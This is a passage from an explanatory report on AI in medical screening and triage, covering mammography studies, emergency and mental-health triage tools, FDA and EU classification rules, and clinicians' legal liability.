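ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, tested AI as a replacement for one of the two radiologists on every mammogram. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports on 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, as did the AI, each without seeing the others' answers. If any of the three found a mammogram suspicious, two radiologists discussed it. The researchers then worked out which women each combination of readers would have sent to the discussion.

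| First readers | Sent to discussion | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI only | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |

Replacing a radiologist with AI increased the number of discussions by 21%, because the AI and the remaining radiologist often flagged different mammograms. But the discussions filtered out most of the false alarms, and recalls fell by 4%. For every 100,000 women, the programme would save 100,000 readings by radiologists and add 1,562 discussions. Even if each discussion took both radiologists five times as long as a reading, the programme would keep about 84% of the time saved.

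That saving is smaller than it sounds. The Norwegian study *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* reports that a radiologist needs only 30 to 60 seconds to read a screening mammogram, so 100,000 readings take about 830 to 1,670 hours. It found that replacing one reader with AI would have a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload, because they also do other work, such as examining women with symptoms.

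Using AI as the only first reader would have detected almost as many cancers with 47% fewer recalls. Radiologists would still have decided whom to recall among the 3,162 women the AI flagged, but no clinician would have looked at the mammograms of the other 94%.

This design cannot show how many more interval cancers such a system would lead to. If the AI missed a cancer that a radiologist noticed, the woman was treated and her cancer never became an interval cancer. Dembrower and colleagues acknowledge that follow-up therefore won't let them compare interval cancers between the combinations of readers.

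The discussions also show that a human check can discard a model's correct answers. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes a later analysis of the same study. Radiologists recalled 4.6% of women flagged only by the AI and 14.2% of those flagged by only one radiologist. Yet 22% of the recalled women flagged by the AI had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged by a radiologist.

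Of every 1,000 women the AI flagged, about 46 were recalled and ten were found to have cancer, compared with 142 and five for a single radiologist. The radiologists may have dismissed other cancers that only the AI had noticed, as the second readers in Sossavi and colleagues' experiment did. They may have distrusted the AI, but the signs of cancer may also have been harder for a person to see, and they knew that two colleagues had already found nothing suspicious.

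### Deciding alone when certain

The Danish screeners wanted to rely on a model when it was certain. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) reports that a team led by Sarah Verboom at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands tested this idea on mammograms from 41,469 Dutch screening examinations from 2003 to 2018. The team used half of the data to choose its thresholds and the other half to test them.

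Under the team's rule, the model estimates the probability of cancer and how uncertain that estimate is. If the uncertainty and the probability are both low, the woman gets a normal result. If the uncertainty is low and the probability is high, the programme recalls her. Two radiologists read all the other mammograms.

The team compared several measures of uncertainty and chose entropy, which is highest when a probability is 50% and falls as it approaches 0% or 100%. For a probability p:

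entropy = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

If the probability of cancer is 10%, then:

entropy = 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.152 ≈ 0.47

*BI-RADS prediction of mammographic masses using uncertainty information* (2025) applies the same measure to another mammography model. The paper gives a value of 0.47 for a probability of 10% and 1 for 50%. A probability of 90% also gives 0.47, because 90% and 10% are equally far from 50%.

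The team applied the formula to the average probability for the most suspicious area, so the result measures confidence rather than how far repeated predictions spread. Anna and Peter, the two invented applicants, would both have an entropy of 0.88 because their predictions averaged 70%, even though Peter's varied far more.

In the test, the model's output was certain for 38% of the examinations. Its AUC was 0.96 for these and 0.87 for the rest, so the model was more dependable when its output was certain. The programme as a whole would have performed about as well as with two radiologists reading every examination, recalling 23.6 women per 1,000 instead of 23.9 and finding 6.6 cancers per 1,000 instead of 6.7.

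These results support the screeners' wish to rely on a model more when it is certain, at least for mammograms. They also suggest that the model tends to be certain about the clearer cases. Verboom told Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, that radiologists made more mistakes on the examinations the AI was uncertain about. The rule would therefore leave radiologists with a harder set of mammograms, many of them from younger women with dense breasts.

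Of the cancers that radiologists found at screening, the rule would have missed one that the model had classified as certain. The patient was a 52-year-old woman with DCIS. Two radiologists had disagreed about her mammogram, which the first considered normal and the second suspicious. The model's prediction had an entropy of 0.57, which corresponds to a probability of about 13%.

A woman with a true 13% chance of cancer would be worth recalling, since only about 18% of the women recalled in PRAIM's AI group had cancer. If the model was poorly calibrated, her real chance could have been much lower. But the example still shows a weakness of entropy, which treats 13% and 87% as equally certain. Chow's rule would require much more certainty to send a woman home than to recall her, because a missed cancer does more harm than an unnecessary test.

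The cases the model is certain about include recalls as well as normal results. About 19% of recalls would come from the model alone, or four to five for every 1,000 women screened. The Danish screeners might have accepted these, because a recall only sends a woman for further tests. But the model would also send about 375 of every 1,000 women home without anyone looking at their mammograms, which clearly exceeds the limit the screeners set.

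Verboom suggests that the public might accept the system more readily if radiologists also reviewed the AI's recalls. In a paper quoted by AJMC, the team likewise proposes letting AI alone read only the mammograms it classifies with certainty as low-risk. This is the opposite of the Danish condition that a model should confirm and not reject.

The two groups want to automate different decisions partly because their easy cases differ. A breast screening programme recalls about 24 of every 1,000 women, so it can save time mainly by clearing healthy women. The Danish clinic invites most applicants to an interview, so its screeners would save more time by automating the clear acceptances.

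A wrong rejection is also easier to discover in breast screening than at the Danish clinic. A woman whose cancer the model misses may come back for the next screening, and if she develops symptoms first, her cancer enters the interval cancer figures. An applicant the clinic wrongly turns away may never return. Good results from letting a model send women home are therefore weak support for letting one reject psychiatric patients.

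### Sorting emergency patients

In emergency departments, a model can change how soon patients receive care without turning anyone away. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, 2026) describes a tool that three American departments introduced between 2021 and 2023. Levin works for Danaher, the company behind the tool.

The tool uses information that nurses already collect, such as age, vital signs and the main complaint. It estimates the probability that the patient will need critical care, emergency surgery or admission to hospital. If the probability of critical care or emergency surgery passes a threshold, the tool recommends one of the two most urgent levels on a five-level scale. Otherwise, the probability of admission guides the choice among the other three. The nurse sees the recommendation with an explanation and can choose a different level.

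After the departments introduced the tool, the share of visits in the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9% to 35.4%. That is about 10,500 more visits in those levels over 180 days than if the share had stayed the same. The median time patients spent in the department fell by 19 minutes, or about 16 minutes after adjustment for other changes.

Unlike patients turned away by a clinic, patients sorted low here often go to a fast-track area, where they may receive treatment sooner than patients in the middle group. The danger is that a seriously ill patient is sent there and staff recognise the illness too late. Levin's analysis covers time and money, so it doesn't show whether this happened more often.

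*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found that tools gave too low a priority in 2% to 17.2% of cases. The studies defined this error differently, and the one with the lowest rate may have counted only errors likely to cause harm. In a study of 126 assessments, 11% gave too low a priority, but none of these involved life-threatening symptoms.

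None of the studies in the review reported serious harm attributable to AI triage. This is reassuring, but the evidence is limited because the study with the 17.2% rate covered only 877 assessments. Even if researchers had followed up every patient and found no serious harm, the true rate could still have been about one in 300. At that rate, a service that assessed 30,000 people a year could seriously harm about 100 of them.

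### A referral tool for talking therapies

Of the tools that services already use, Limbic Access is the closest to the Danish proposal. It is a chatbot for people who refer themselves to NHS Talking Therapies, the English services that treat adults with common problems such as depression and anxiety. In *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency*, Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues (2023) studied 64,862 patients at nine services, about a third of whom had used the chatbot. Several of the researchers work for Limbic, the company that makes the chatbot.

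The chatbot first checks eligibility criteria such as age and where the person lives, but it doesn't turn anyone away because of their symptoms. It then asks the person to describe the problem in their own words and gives them questionnaires on depression, anxiety and daily functioning. The services used the answers to decide how long each patient's assessment should be, with shorter appointments for simpler or milder cases. A clinician still carried out the assessment.

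This version of triage relied largely on questionnaire scores. The evidence that it helps is promising but uncertain. Rollwage and colleagues found that patients who used the chatbot had shorter assessments and waits, dropped out less, changed treatment level less often and recovered better. But patients were not randomly assigned, and although the researchers adjusted for severity, they had no demographic information on patients who came by other routes. People who chose the chatbot may therefore have differed in ways that also helped them recover.

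By 2026, the tool was doing something closer to diagnosis. *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness* (Mircea, McFadyen and colleagues, 2026) describes reports for clinicians that list a patient's most likely main and secondary problems. When the AI's assessment is uncertain, it gives the patient further questionnaires, for example on panic or social anxiety. If a patient indicates an acute risk of suicide, the chatbot directs them to emergency services and alerts the clinic.

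In a survey by Mircea and colleagues, 131 clinicians rated assessments with these reports as less demanding and easier than assessments without them. Most of the researchers again worked for Limbic, and the survey didn't test whether the reports improved clinicians' decisions. A clinician who has read "panic disorder" before meeting John might ask fewer questions about depression. The later assessment is a safeguard only if the clinician is still willing to disagree with the report.

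Limbic Access nevertheless meets more of the Danish screeners' conditions than PrISM does. It collects the patient's own words, checks for suicide risk, measures severity and leaves the diagnosis to a clinician. It also responds to uncertainty by collecting more information instead of only displaying a warning.

### What happened to the people sorted low

The other programmes met fewer of the conditions. PRAIM's labels and the Dutch rule depend on the model's certainty, but MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and the emergency tool score every case. Most programmes kept a clinician involved with patients the model rated low, though often for less time or with fewer colleagues.

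| Programme | Who looks at people sorted low | Evidence of harm to them |
|---|---|---|
| PRAIM | Two radiologists | 20 cancers found despite the label, but no interval cancer figures yet |
| MASAI | One radiologist | Interval cancers for the whole AI group, not for low-risk women alone |
| ScreenTrustCAD, with AI and one radiologist | One radiologist | No way to compare interval cancers with the usual system |
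| Dutch certainty rule | Nobody, if the model is certain | One missed cancer in a test on old examinations |
| Emergency triage tool | A nurse, then the staff who treat the patient | None in Levin's analysis |
| Limbic Access | A clinician, sometimes in a shorter appointment | Changes of treatment level, with increases and decreases combined |

The figures for Limbic Access come closest to measuring mistakes in how a mental health service sorts patients. If a patient starts with too little support, a therapist may later move them to a more intensive treatment. But Rollwage and colleagues counted moves in both directions together, and only among patients who finished treatment. A patient who gave up after receiving too little help would count as a dropout, not as a sorting mistake.

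A service could learn more by counting moves to more intensive treatment separately and contacting patients who dropped out. It could also give full-length assessments to a random sample of the patients sorted low and compare the results with those from the shorter assessments. If the full-length assessments found many more patients with severe depression or a risk of suicide, the service would know that it was giving some people too little time.

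## How does the law separate triage tools from diagnostic tools?

American regulators put triage software and diagnostic software for medical scans in separate categories. European law classes software mainly by the harm that a wrong decision could cause. In both systems, a product's category depends on the use its maker intends, and neither system separates triage from diagnosis quite where the Danish screeners do.

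### Radiology software in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats any software that analyses medical images as a medical device. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines four types of this software for radiology.

| Type | What the software does | What its maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Triage and notification | Alerts clinicians to scans that may be urgent | That triage works, for example that clinicians review urgent scans sooner |
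| Detection | Marks areas that may be abnormal | That clinicians read images better with it |
| Diagnosis | Describes how suspicious a lesion is for cancer | That clinicians read images better with it |
| Detection and diagnosis | Finds and describes fractures, lesions and other signs of disease | That clinicians with the intended users' training and experience read images better with it |

The FDA created the triage device type in 2018, when it authorised Viz.ai's ContaCT. Under the FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020), a triage tool may not mark anything on a scan or remove a scan from the queue, and usual care continues for every patient. The FDA's *Product Classification* adds that the tool may not pass on anything from its analysis beyond triage and notification.

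These limits are stricter than those in several of the screening programmes. The "normal" label in PRAIM would not fit the triage type, because it shows radiologists the model's result for a mammogram. The Dutch certainty rule would not fit either, because it removes mammograms from the queue.

The FDA also lists the risks of triage software. An alert about one patient can delay the review of another patient's scan, and clinicians may misuse the tool's output to make a diagnosis, as a radiologist would by reading a scan less carefully because there was no alert. The FDA's safeguards, testing and labelling, can warn radiologists about this misuse but can't prevent it.

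A triage tool may need to recognise many diseases. Hall (2026), in *FDA Clears Emerging AI Triage Software for Nine Findings on Abdominopelvic CT*, reports the clearance of a tool that looks for problems such as a perforated bowel or a collapsed lung. Although it has to detect signs of disease, it is legally a triage tool because of how clinicians are meant to use its output.

All four types belong to class II, the middle of the FDA's three risk classes. American law therefore puts diagnostic software for radiology in the same class as triage software, but it limits what each type may do and requires different evidence for each. A good record in one task does not count as proof of ability in another, which matches Jacovi and colleagues' view of when a track record justifies trust.

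The FDA has defended this approach. In October 2025, the company Harrison.ai asked it to exempt some software of all four types from review before sale. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the FDA refused in April 2026. The agency explained that testing whether software can find a lesion requires different methods from testing whether it can judge a lesion a clinician has already found.

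The petition also argued that radiologists would readily notice if a change made a tool less safe. The FDA disagreed, because nobody may know the true diagnosis until after the software has contributed to a mistake. Without a biopsy, a radiologist often can't tell whether a flag on a mammogram is right. The experiments on automation bias support the FDA's view, since even experienced radiologists missed cancers that the AI had not marked.

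### When decision support is not a device

Some software that advises clinicians is not legally a device at all. Congress created this exemption in 2016, and the FDA revised its interpretation in January 2026, as the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as the electrical trace of a heartbeat.
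2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health care professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

Until 2026, software that recommended a single diagnosis or treatment usually counted as a device. The FDA still does not exempt such software, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. In the FDA's examples, the urgency of the decision matters more than whether the software is used for triage or diagnosis.

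| Software for clinicians | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Suggests a single diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results when the alternatives are highly improbable | Does not intend to enforce the device rules |
| Recommends either conservative treatment or a spine surgeon for chronic low back pain | Does not intend to enforce the device rules |
| Recommends what to do about acute back pain after an injury | Enforces the device rules |
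| Uses a radiologist's findings to advise whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre | Enforces the device rules |

The stroke tool, which performs triage, faces stricter rules than the tool that suggests a diagnosis. The FDA gives automation bias as a reason. The agency expects clinicians to rely on software more when a decision is urgent, because they have little time to consider anything else.

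PrISM could meet the first two criteria. It could also meet the third, because psychologists count as health care professionals and a ranked list of treatments can qualify. The prototype would probably fail the fourth, because the FDA recommends telling clinicians about the training data and the results of validation studies, and the Danish screeners saw no accuracy figures.

Software that sends "clear yeses" straight to an interview would be harder to exempt from device regulation, because no professional would review the recommendation first. Adding the suicide-risk alarm that the screeners wanted could also make the software a device and bring it under stricter rules, since the FDA regulates alarms for life-threatening conditions.

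The fourth criterion concerns whether clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation. Clinicians who can review it may still not do so, and the nurses and physicians in Choudhury and colleagues' study often accepted wrong advice.

### A test that works without a clinician

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness. In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the eye for the condition. The authorisation, which Innolitics reproduces, allows the software to "automatically detect" more-than-mild cases in adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy.

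No clinician has to interpret the photographs. If the photographs are good enough, the software recommends either referring the patient to an eye specialist or testing again in 12 months. The FDA called this a "screening decision" in an announcement reproduced by Drug Discovery and Development. The company called the same product a "diagnostic system" in an announcement published by the University of Iowa Research Park (2018). The FDA calls this type of device "retinal diagnostic software", and the definition in its product database, *TPLC*, refers to "diagnostic screening".

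A referral works like triage because a specialist examines the patient before any treatment. After a negative result, the patient is told that no specialist is needed for now, and no clinician checks the photographs. The software therefore operates more independently when it clears a patient than when it reports disease.

In a trial of more than 900 adults, the software had a sensitivity of 87.3% and a specificity of 89.5%, according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018). If a clinic tested 1,000 people and 200 of them had more than mild retinopathy, the software would refer about 175 of the 200, along with 84 people who do not need a referral. The other 25 people with the disease would be told to come back in a year.

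The Danish screeners would probably object to those 25 results, because they did not want a model to turn anyone away. The repeat test offers some protection if patients attend it and the disease does not progress too far before then.

IDx-DR is also in class II, the same class as a triage tool that is not allowed to remove any scans from the queue. The class therefore does not show whether a clinician will look at a patient's case. Human review matters more in Health Education England's guidance, which treats triage as high-risk if some patients receive no such review. The guidance also suggests that unresolved questions about regulation and liability make organisations more cautious about autonomous AI. However, it is advice on building clinicians' confidence and does not set legal risk classes.

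### The Danish tool under Rule 11

Denmark applies the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which covers software that its maker intends for purposes such as diagnosing, predicting or treating disease. Rule 11 sets the software's risk class.

| What the software is for | Class |
|---|---|
| Informing decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
| Informing such decisions when they could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery | IIb |
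| Informing such decisions when they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health | III |
| Other purposes, except monitoring the body's functions | I |

Makers of class I software can usually declare for themselves that it meets the rules. An independent organisation has to assess software in class IIa or above.

The EU's rule for classifying medical software does not mention triage, but *MDCG 2019-11*, the EU's guidance on such software, draws on an international framework that does. The framework groups triage with aids to diagnosis and ranks both below software that makes a diagnosis itself.

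If a company sold PrISM as a triage tool, the software would send some applicants straight to an interview and leave the others to a screener. Rule 11 would probably apply even if the company called the software administrative, because the model predicts treatment from symptoms and its output affects who gets a diagnostic interview. Class IIa seems likely if a separate check catches suicide risk, because most mistakes would then waste an interview or make someone wait.

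Now suppose the company sells PrISM as a diagnostic aid. A psychologist sees "panic disorder, 83%" before interviewing John but makes the diagnosis after hearing his answers. A wrong suggestion could still contribute to John spending 12 weeks on the wrong programme. For someone with a mild to moderate disorder, this would usually delay recovery without causing serious deterioration, so class IIa again seems likely.

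The class would probably change only if the company gave the model more independence or removed a safeguard. A sorter that rejected applicants could leave someone at risk of suicide without help, which might put it in class IIb or even class III. A tool that chose John's treatment without an interview could also move up a class. The company and the independent assessor would have to judge how serious the possible harm is, and they could place even the two supervised versions above class IIa.

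Rule 11 therefore supports the screeners' view that a model should not reject people without a check. It gives less support to their distinction between triage and diagnosis, as long as a psychologist still makes the diagnosis.

### What the AI Act adds

For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act adds duties such as managing risks, keeping records and providing human oversight. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, that needs an independent assessment, or because the Act lists its use separately. Both versions of PrISM would be high-risk for the first reason if they were in class IIa.

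The separate list includes systems for triaging emergency patients. The Danish clinic is not an emergency service, but the list also covers systems that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for essential services, including health care. A sorter that helps decide who can receive treatment at a public clinic could fall into this second category. A diagnostic aid for patients the clinic has already invited to an interview probably would not.

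The difference could affect when the duties begin. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a 2026 article in The National Law Review, gives the dates as postponed by an amendment. The duties will apply to the listed uses, including emergency triage, from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2, 2028. If the sorter counts as a system for assessing eligibility, European law would be stricter about triage than about diagnosis in this respect, because the sorter would face the duties eight months before the diagnostic aid.

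Article 14 of the Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias (which the Act mentions by name), interpret the system's output, and ignore or override that output.

A warning on the screen might help meet this duty, but the trial cited by Sánchez suggests that awareness alone may not prevent mistakes. Hiding the model's output for a random sample of applications would give a clinic better evidence that its oversight works.

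### Does liability discourage reliance?

The FDA's definitions leave diagnostic decisions to clinicians, so a clinician who uses AI may still have to defend a mistake in court. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested how people might judge such a case in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. They asked American adults to imagine a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed (652 participants) or lung cancer (682 participants).

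The researchers varied what participants learned about the AI. Some read that the radiologist had not used AI, others that the AI had also missed the problem, and others that the AI had flagged it and the radiologist had disagreed. The table shows the share of participants who thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care.

| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
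| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI flagged it | 73% | 79% |

Participants were harsher on a radiologist who had overruled a correct AI flag. When the AI had also missed the problem, their judgements did not differ significantly from those about a radiologist who had worked without AI.

These results suggest that fear of a lawsuit would make radiologists more likely to follow a flag. A radiologist who dismisses one risks extra blame if the flag was right, and can avoid that risk by recalling the patient. More recalls could catch some cancers but would also lead to more unnecessary tests. Liability gives radiologists much less reason to doubt an AI that finds nothing, even though the AI's failures to flag seem to have caused more harm than its false alarms in the mammography experiments.

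Liability might still give clinicians a reason to refuse a tool altogether, because a flag leaves a record that a patient's lawyer can use. This could explain some of clinicians' concern about accountability, but not why they would accept AI for triage and refuse it for diagnosis, since a triage tool's flags can also be used against them.

Information about the AI's errors can reduce the blame on a radiologist who overrules it. In the brain bleed case, participants who learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms were considerably more lenient towards a radiologist who had overruled one. In breast screening, the share of false alarms may be far higher because cancer is so rare. A hospital that records how often its tool is wrong would therefore help its radiologists explain why they sometimes overrule it.

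The participants worked alone on short written cases, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the evidence together. All the cases involved missed disease, so they do not show how jurors would judge a clinician who treated a patient unnecessarily because of a false alarm. The results may matter even less to the Danish psychologists, because injured patients in Denmark usually seek compensation through a public scheme that does not require proof that a clinician was at fault.
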